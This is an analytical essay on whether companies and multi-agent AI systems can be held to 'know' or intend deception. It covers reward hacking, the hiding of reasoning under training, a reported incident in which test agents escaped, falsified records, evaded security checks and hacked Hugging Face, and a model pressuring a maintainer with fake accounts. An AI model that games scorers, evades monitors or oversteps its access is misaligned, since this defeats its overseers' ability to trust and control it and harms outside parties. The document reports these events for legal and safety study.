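The findings are a warning to the company that runs the system. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If managers know that their automatic check has been accepting cheats and that other agents copy whatever it accepts, but they keep the check and go on publishing the results, they may be reckless about those results. This is close to what Erickson means by structural scienter.

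The newest models cheat less in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the AI security startup Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both cheated at a rate of 4.1 percent, and several other companies' models had double-digit rates. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because gpt-5.6-luna also rarely cheated alone but nearly always did so after seeing one accepted cheat.

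### Whether written reasoning can prove intent

An investigator who wants to know why an agent cheated will usually start with its written reasoning, which can be remarkably frank. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a passage can help either side, because it shows that the agent had considered what it was doing but may also suggest that the agent thought this was allowed.

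Silence is much harder to interpret, because training can produce it. OpenAI found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" about cheating left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. Vaid cites a 2026 experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only models' final actions also led to concealed cheating. The concealed cheating carried over to tasks the models had not seen. A developer can therefore end up with silent models without penalising their written reasoning.

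A penalty on reasoning favours text that leaves the cheating out, and training would strengthen that pattern whether or not the model aimed to hide anything. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the models learned to lie. Similarly, a company that disciplines staff for writing e-mails about defects will get fewer such e-mails, but not everyone who stays silent will be doing so deliberately. The decision to apply the penalty may be more useful evidence of intent. OpenAI applied it in research and then advised other developers against it. A developer who applied it to make the logs look clean for regulators would be in a very different position.

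According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors. Developers can easily break such policies by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 percent of written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. This doesn't establish that those models learned to hide anything, but lawyers who want to rely on what a model's reasoning includes or omits will need to ask how the developer trained the model.

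Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave models questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They first trained some of the models to admit when a hint influenced them, then trained all of them in a setting that rewarded following the hints. Afterwards, undetected cheating made up 6 percent of responses from the models trained to admit influence, compared with 88 percent from the others. The models with that training acknowledged a hint's influence 94 percent of the time, and the others did so 10 percent of the time.

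These last two figures help an investigator judge what to infer when a model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model never mentions a hint that didn't influence it. A prepared model that was influenced by a hint has only a 6 percent chance of not mentioning it, so its silence is good evidence that the hint had no effect. For an unprepared model the chance is 90 percent, so its silence is almost no evidence. The same reasoning applies to a tester that deletes failing tests without explaining why. An investigator should find out how often that model explains itself in comparable cases before inferring anything from the missing explanation.

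### How people ascribe knowledge to companies and machines

If a case reaches a jury, ordinary people will decide what a company or its software knew. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how people make such judgements. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds, which left 513.

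Each participant read a short story about a farming company whose potato fields are managed by "Jarvis", who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Stuart and Kneer varied three things:

- Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis either knew or didn't know about the pollution.
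- A dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

This gave 12 versions, with about 43 readers each. They rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

Knowledge had by far the largest effect on judgments of both wrongness and blame. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot did not significantly affect how wrong participants thought the action was. The company received about as much blame as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. Participants attributed knowledge and desire to all three about equally.

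Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say that a robot "knew" something mean it only as a figure of speech. They showed participants four descriptions on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If participants had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot, but they did not.

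Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and fell short when it didn't (p = 0.078). There was much clearer evidence that outcomes affected blame differently for different kinds of agent (p < 0.001). Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people who see real harm look for a human to hold responsible, and so are reluctant to let a machine take the blame.

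The company version may matter most for juries. Participants read that Jarvis Ltd. knew about the pollution, and they rated its knowledge and blame much as they rated the employee's, although the story named no employee who knew. Jurors may therefore find it natural to say that a company knew something without asking who in the company knew it. If so, jurors given an instruction like the one in the Exxon trial, which required a single official to have the whole state of mind, would have to set aside an ordinary way of speaking.

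By contrast, people were more willing to say that Jarvis wanted the pollution if Jarvis knew about it, but the average ratings for desire still stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The participants evidently saw a difference between knowing about a harm and wanting it. Jurors who do the same might accept that a company's files contained the truth and still doubt that the company meant to deceive anyone. They would find recklessness more easily, because it doesn't require the company to have wanted to mislead investors.

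If people do look for a human to blame when an AI system causes serious harm, vendors and managers may not gain much by blaming the software in front of a jury. This is a guess based on one story about fertiliser, and Stuart and Kneer mention earlier work by Malle and colleagues, which found that people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions. Jurors also hear days of evidence, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and many of them will have used AI systems far more than people had in 2021.

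The study also gave each version of Jarvis an undivided state of mind. Stuart and Kneer suggest testing groups made up of humans, AI systems or both, but a test of collective scienter would need a story in which the knowledge is split. For example, one employee at Jarvis Ltd. could know what is in the fertiliser and another could know how close the fields are to the wells, with neither aware of what the other knows. If readers blamed that company as much as one whose manager knew everything, jurors would probably be open to combining employees' knowledge unless a judge told them not to.

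## Investigations of real incidents involving AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in. Three days later, while OpenAI was still investigating, Fortune (2026) reported a question that anyone investigating an agent system might ask: "Did the top-level agent know about the hacking", or had its sub-agents drifted away from its values?

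No agent was in charge at the start, although the question assumes that one was. OpenAI had launched the agents separately and meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate and organised themselves. The fullest account of what the agents knew is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, 26 August, is the main source on what the company's staff knew.

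The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

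OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to be unusually persistent. METR estimates that this model ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

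### The message board and its coordinator

The agents ran in separate containers but could all fetch software from the same internal package repository. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave short notes in the repository and asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

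The board was a memory store that nobody had designed, and it let agents pass on work when their budgets ran out. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent began assigning work to others.

This made it a kind of orchestrator, though no one at OpenAI had appointed it. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 percent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 percent by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

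To answer the question in Fortune, then, the nearest thing to a top-level agent did know about the hacking. It assigned some of the work in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it was supposed to break into. But it didn't lead the attack, and it seems to have stopped pursuing it when no connection turned up.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent that had access to somebody's e-mail credentials asked the board for consent to write to a researcher and request a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, got no reply and went ahead.

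### Falsified records and a check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag without using the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up that check, so, as METR understands it, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

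Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool a reader that wasn't there. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, because the agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. METR used an AI classifier to examine 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it classified 97 of them as looking for information about the scorer or access to it.

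At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the falsifications it noticed were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that managed to erase or rewrite an earlier entry.

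METR found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and it guesses that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, METR's is more convincing because it describes particular entries that don't match what the agent ran.

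In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about falsifying records always meant to trick the automated scorer, not people. One wrote, "Our fake could be detailed enough." Agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, and the clearest examples concerned people at Hugging Face. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it a routine diagnostic.

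It is debatable whether an agent that fools a scorer deceives its overseer. A scorer is a program, but OpenAI's researchers use its results to judge what a model can do, so a faked pass on an impossible task would have given them a false measurement. The agents seem to have been trying only to pass, and the researchers' false belief would have been a side effect. But the risk of misleading whoever reads the scores is fairly obvious, so an agent that faked a pass could be the equivalent of a reckless employee even if it never considered the researchers.

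The agents also wrote very often about getting past automated security checks, both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. Getting past these checks is closer to deceiving an overseer, since they exist to alert people to problems. METR describes the attempts it saw as short-sighted. An agent typically worked around a check because the check blocked its next step, without any plan to keep people from finding out.

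Little of this was completed deception. An agent that makes a false test entry, and then writes in the same transcript that the test worked, has hidden nothing from anyone who reads the whole transcript. The plans to deceive are better documented than the results, and the missing check doesn't excuse those plans. An investor's claim would fail because nobody relied on the false entries, but an overseer deciding whether to trust the model again would care more about the plan.

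### What combining the agents' knowledge adds

Many of these agents individually had the whole intent. An agent that planned a fake record to convince the scorer it had used the specified flaw knew it hadn't. That knowledge and purpose are enough under the respondeat superior approach. The high managerial agent approach gives the same result, since more than 15 percent of the coordinator's assignments were about manipulating transcripts. Investigators also had little need to infer that some unidentified agent had committed fraud, because METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

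The agents mostly combined information and skill. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and the next day another gained the ability to run commands on the company's servers. METR thinks the group reached several goals that no single agent would have reached. This pooling explains how the agents got so far, but it isn't needed to show what they intended. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents in Vaid's experiments gave similar reasons for copying a teammate's cheat.

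In the billing example, a memory note could leave one instance with the purpose and another with the facts. The message board could have separated them in the same way, but its notes usually contained both. For example, the founder told its successor that the board could already produce flags and that the scorer would reject them.

An innocent participant is easiest to imagine among agents that were following another agent's assignment. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the classifier identified 25 as having joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. If one of them only had to list the computers on a network and didn't know why, an investigator could apply the innocent-agent doctrine and attribute the result to the agent that gave the order, without combining the agents' knowledge.

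Pooling the agents' knowledge would also give strange results. One agent recognised another's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away. If everything known on the board counted as the group's knowledge, what this agent recognised would count against the group, although the agent behaved better than nearly all the others. The Sixth Circuit faced a similar problem in *Omnicare*, where the employee with the damaging knowledge was the one who had tried to raise the alarm.

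The agents' aims for the vetoed e-mail can't be added up into a collective aim, because one agent was considering sending it and another wanted to stop it. The board's rules still produced a decision not to send it. If the board had intentions of its own, they came from a procedure for settling disagreements, as List and Pettit's theory of group agents would suggest. But agents sometimes ignored requests to hold, overwrote each other's work or impersonated each other by accident, so the evidence for treating the 1,200 agents as one is weak.

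It is also unclear which agents would belong to the group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the board. If the system includes every agent OpenAI launched, collective scienter would attribute a plan to falsify records to a system in which most agents had never encountered that plan. If it includes only the agents that used the board, the investigator has already identified the ones that were communicating, and most of the useful evidence about intent is in their individual transcripts.

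METR searched its transcripts and found that nearly all the agents never considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. Between three and six considered it, but none did it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. An overseer who wants agents to report what other agents do would have to give them a channel for reporting and instruct them to use it. Each agent that stayed silent would then be disobeying an instruction, so there would be less need to ask what the group intended.

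### What OpenAI's staff knew before the restart

The message board of 8 July was not the agents' first. OpenAI's report describes earlier ones, and several people at the company had come across them:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
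| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the repository | OpenAI took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
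| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led staff to evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, or how significant the agents' communication was. Some of the company's responders had known about the board for more than a week. This is an example of divided knowledge in a company, and the missing fact was important. A leader who knew only that an intruder had exploited a flaw might reasonably fix it and carry on, unaware that the agents were sharing methods and could be expected to look for another way in.

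Restarting an evaluation can't be fraud by itself because it isn't a statement to anyone. But suppose a spokesperson had told customers on 8 July that OpenAI kept its test agents under strict control. Under *Southland*, the responders' knowledge from 27 June would not count unless one of them had contributed to the statement. Under *Omnicare*, it would probably not count either, because on-call staff are unlikely to be senior managers. Collective scienter would combine the responders' knowledge with the spokesperson's statement.

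A plaintiff would do better to rely on the outage. OpenAI doesn't suggest that its leaders were unaware of the compromised repository, and a senior manager who knew about it might have let a claim of "strict control" stand. OpenAI would answer that it had dealt with the problem. It removed the shared credential that the agents had exploited, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the repository's developer. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about. On these facts, the leaders look careless at worst, which isn't enough to establish scienter.

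Under Erickson's structural approach, a court would ask why the finding of 27 June did not reach the leaders. OpenAI explains that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it now plans fixed triggers for escalating such reports. This suggests that the company had no established way to report such findings to its leaders, which is different from blocking the reports. The explanation will be much less persuasive if a similar finding fails to reach them again.

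OpenAI also had evidence of the agents' activity in its files. It says that the monitors it has since deployed, which read agents' written reasoning, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, it had used such monitors mainly on internal coding work. In Perrier's terms, the company probably could have run a quick search but didn't, so it had constructive knowledge but not actual knowledge. OpenAI's estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since the company already knew what to look for when it made the estimate.

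### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a securities claim, so the state doesn't have to meet the *Tellabs* test.

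"Knowingly" covers two different things. One is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable and chose to remove protections when testing them. The state hardly needs to combine different people's knowledge to show this, because the company removed the protections on purpose and has said so. The other is that OpenAI knew the testing was not under control. This doesn't follow from the first, because someone can know that a test is dangerous and still honestly believe it is under control.

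The other is that OpenAI knew its agents had already escaped. The complaint more cautiously alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports just as broadly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. "Ignored" implies having seen the signs, which fits the staff who found the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, although they may have honestly thought it harmless. "Missed" implies not having seen them, which fits the leaders if OpenAI's account of them is right. The complaint's introduction refers only to OpenAI as a whole, so it leaves open whose state of mind the state would have to prove.

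Other parts of the complaint depend less on knowledge. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. Bonta, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Such a culture could explain why nobody stopped the run in June, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone who described the company's testing to the public was lying.

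The state also alleges that the models were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that they "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The complaint also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. These allegations could help the company by giving it an excuse for not knowing what its agents were doing. The state's best reply is that a company aware of this tendency should not have assured anyone that it was watching closely.

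That reply is stronger the more often the company had lost control before. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The total is weak evidence of what the company knew in early July unless staff had noticed many of those cases by then. OpenAI found some of its earlier problems only when it reviewed old transcripts after the attack.

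CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

### The limits of the investigation

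METR's report reveals little about what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all of its transcripts are from 7 July or later. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation was outside the agreed scope. The public therefore depends on OpenAI, now a defendant, for what its staff knew on 27 June and 5 July. Its admission about 27 June is believable because it is damaging. But its statement that its leaders didn't know about the board helps the company, and no outsider has published a test of it.

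The evidence about the agents is better but still has gaps. METR could not question the research model that ran most of them, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. Investigators therefore couldn't rerun it to test, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that no scorer was reading their transcripts.

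The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, and found the model unreliable. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, its summary of the malicious change that an agent had labelled a routine diagnostic didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

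These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, and the quoted passages of reasoning are in the agents' own words. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less secure because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but its report drew partly on METR's work, so the two aren't fully independent. Some falsified entries may also have escaped notice, since the most successful ones would be the hardest to find.

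OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it indicates otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost this way. It also acknowledges considering how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A court-appointed investigator would have less reason to worry about this because it would not depend on companies' invitations.

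### Claude Mythos 5 and the question asked separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed an incident from one of its own tests. In the July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

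Its October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful.

Concluding from these two results that the model knew it was doing harm would combine one instance's knowledge with another's conduct, because one instance gave the answer and another carried out the attack. This is easier to defend than it would be for two employees, because copies of the same model have the same training, and the attacking instance could probably have given the same answer if asked. But being able to recognise the harm doesn't show that the instance took it into account during the attack.

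The replays provide better evidence because they put the fact that the target was a real outsider in the attacking instance's own context. An instance that had just read this and attacked anyway ignored an obvious warning, which is close to recklessness. An investigator can reach that conclusion without relying on another instance's answer. The main doubt is whether the model believed the statement, since a model that suspects a test may treat it as part of the scenario.

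Anthropic's assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This judgement carries some weight because a developer has reason to describe its product's behaviour more gently. However, the model aimed its fake accounts at the project's maintainer, who wasn't its overseer. A model that lies to outsiders to finish a task may or may not lie to the people who set it.

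Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test, and the attack rate alone doesn't show which. Only better behaviour would be reassuring about how a model will act on a real project.

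## Laws that define deception by AI, and rules that do without intent

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the state if a model deceives them in certain ways. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or damage on a very large scale. The fourth does not require harm, only that a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

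The clause applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk of the model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

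Most of the false reports discussed so far would fall outside this clause. An agent system that hides failed tests in a customer's billing software deceives the customer, not the developer, and puts no lives at risk. Claude Mythos 5 aimed its fake accounts at a software maintainer, not at Anthropic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer, because they planned to fool OpenAI's scorer and worked around its security checks. They did this during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents didn't make a catastrophe on that scale materially more likely.

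### Whether "a frontier model" includes the rest of the system

The Act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A team of instances with tools and a memory store fits that description, so the clause might cover a whole agent system.

The narrower reading of "frontier model", which covers only the trained model, is more convincing. A frontier model must be trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a script that cuts a summary to 200 words isn't trained at all. The Act also refers to combining a frontier model with "other software", and it excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Those passages would make little sense if the model already included the software around it.

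Under the narrower reading, a tester instance and a writer instance running on the same model are both "a frontier model", because they share the same training. A regulator might then combine what the tester knew with what the writer reported, without finding one instance that had the whole intent. The California Legislature probably didn't have this in mind. The argument fails if the two instances run on different models, so a developer could change the legal result by switching one of them to another model.

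The clause protects "the controls or monitoring" of the developer, so a developer's monitor is part of the oversight. Its records therefore don't count as the model's knowledge.

### Whether "deceptive" requires intent

SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive". The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, and a "technique" is normally used deliberately. But under federal consumer law, an advertisement that is likely to mislead people can be deceptive whatever the advertiser intended.

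The best reading is probably somewhere between these. The Act's definition of an AI model refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so the drafters were willing to describe software by what it aims at. A regulator would then have to show that the model's conduct was aimed at getting past a control by creating a false impression, but not that the model had anything like a conscious wish to deceive. This would cover an agent that disguises a forbidden command to get it through a security check, even if the agent had no plan to keep people from finding out later, but it wouldn't cover an explanation left out because of a word limit.

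The Act treats intent differently in its list of catastrophic crimes, which covers conduct that would be murder, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft requires intent, so a regulator has to imagine a person doing what the model did and ask what that person would have intended. The Act does not use this test for deception, though it could have covered conduct that would be fraud if a human did it.

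### New York, Illinois and the reporting deadline

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes as modelled on California's and New York's laws. Both the New York and Illinois laws repeat California's deception clause almost word for word. New York also copies California's definition of an AI model as a "system". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define "artificial intelligence model", so the argument that it covers a whole agent system is weaker.

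The laws differ more over when a developer must report. California gives the developer 15 days after "discovering" the incident. New York gives it 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the second of these tests.

These deadlines depend on what a company knows, so they raise the problem of scattered knowledge again. Suppose one engineer finds that a model has altered its log, and another, who hasn't spoken to the first, finds that the alteration kept a monitor from raising an alert. It would be odd to say that the company has discovered the incident, because nobody has put the two facts together. In New York and Illinois, a court could more easily hold that the company has learned enough facts, since the test doesn't require anyone to have drawn the conclusion.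 *Bank of New England* would support pooling the engineers' knowledge, because that case also concerned a company's duty to report.

All three laws also prohibit developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Suppose a spokesperson honestly announces that no model has ever evaded the company's monitors, while its safety team has logs of one that did. In a securities case, investors would have to prove the company's scienter. Under these laws, the spokesperson's honesty isn't enough to protect the company, and a court is unlikely to find the announcement reasonable if nobody asked the safety team. This is close to a negligence standard, so there is little need to combine what the spokesperson and the safety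 team knew.

The sanctions are modest compared with the liability in a securities suit. In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation. New York raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations and gives private plaintiffs no right to sue.

California and Illinois also regulate some of the arrangements that a court would examine under structural scienter. In California, large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit that includes an assessment of internal controls. An executive will find it harder to plead ignorance of a concern reported through California's channel, but an employee must first recognise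 the danger and report it.

### A red line drawn by effect

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits that AI should not cross. The first four concern self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. The fifth is that no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists and governance experts, and 24 participants signed it in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice-minister Fu Ying.

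This wording avoids two of the difficulties in the American laws. It applies to an "AI system", which more naturally includes scaffolding and memory, and it requires no intent, only an ability to produce a false belief.

It also covers cases that few people would call deception. If scaffolding regularly cut warnings about hacking ability from a system's safety reports, the system's designers would consistently misunderstand it, although no model had hidden anything. The system would still be dangerous to rely on, so this breadth may be acceptable in a rule about when to stop. The word "consistently" also makes the rule too narrow, because one well-timed deception could do great damage and not be covered.

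The statement makes developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have them show this to their national authorities. Regulators would then not have to prove what a system intended. But the evidence that a system can't consistently fool its own developer, which the developer would have to provide, might include tests that a deceptive system had learned to pass. Neither statement is legally binding.

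### Company rules that look beyond one guilty mind

Australia's Criminal Code goes furthest towards finding a company's intent in its organisation. Prosecutors must first show that an employee, agent or officer committed the prohibited act within the scope of the job. They can then attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to the company if it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. They can prove this through the board or a high managerial agent, or by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The two culture routes don't require a guilty director or manager. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices.

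The Code does let a court add up the conduct of several employees, but only to establish negligence. It lists inadequate systems for conveying information to the right people as evidence, so the pump company's failure to pass on its test results would point to negligence. To establish intent, prosecutors would need more evidence, such as a habit of announcing results without checking them. Australia's Corporations Act also excludes these rules from its chapter on financial services and markets, so they are not a general answer to the problem of misleading investors.

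The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed two rules, one of which decides whose crimes count as the company's. Before the Act, prosecutors usually had to show that someone at the very top of the company, its "directing mind and will", was guilty. In a 1971 case against Tesco, a supermarket manager was too junior to count. Under the 2023 Act, a company is guilty of fraud if a senior manager commits it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the business.

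The Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has applied to large organisations since September 2025. An organisation is guilty if someone who works for it or acts on its behalf commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, even if its managers did not know. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

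Both UK rules make it easier to connect the person who committed a fraud to the company. But they don't solve the problem of scattered knowledge, because they still require one person to have committed the whole fraud, and in the original pump case nobody did.

| Rule | What prosecutors must prove | Possible counterpart for an agent system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian corporate culture | Someone acting for the company did the prohibited act, and its culture encouraged or tolerated this, or it failed to maintain a culture of compliance | An instance gave a false report, and the system's training, instructions or memory notes encouraged or tolerated such reports |
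| UK senior manager | A senior manager committed the whole offence | An orchestrator running a substantial part of the job deceived the overseer |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Someone acting for the company committed fraud to benefit it or its clients | An instance deceived someone, and the operator cannot show that it had reasonable safeguards |

The Australian rule adapts best to agent systems. A company's culture is hard to measure, but an investigator can test what encourages an agent system to misreport by rerunning it without a particular memory note, or without an "accepted" label like the one in Vaid's experiments. Whoever designed the label may not have known its effect, so the result is better evidence about the system than about the company.

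The senior-manager rule adapts less well to systems of AI agents because seniority means little among instances. An orchestrator may differ from its sub-agents only in its instructions and permissions.

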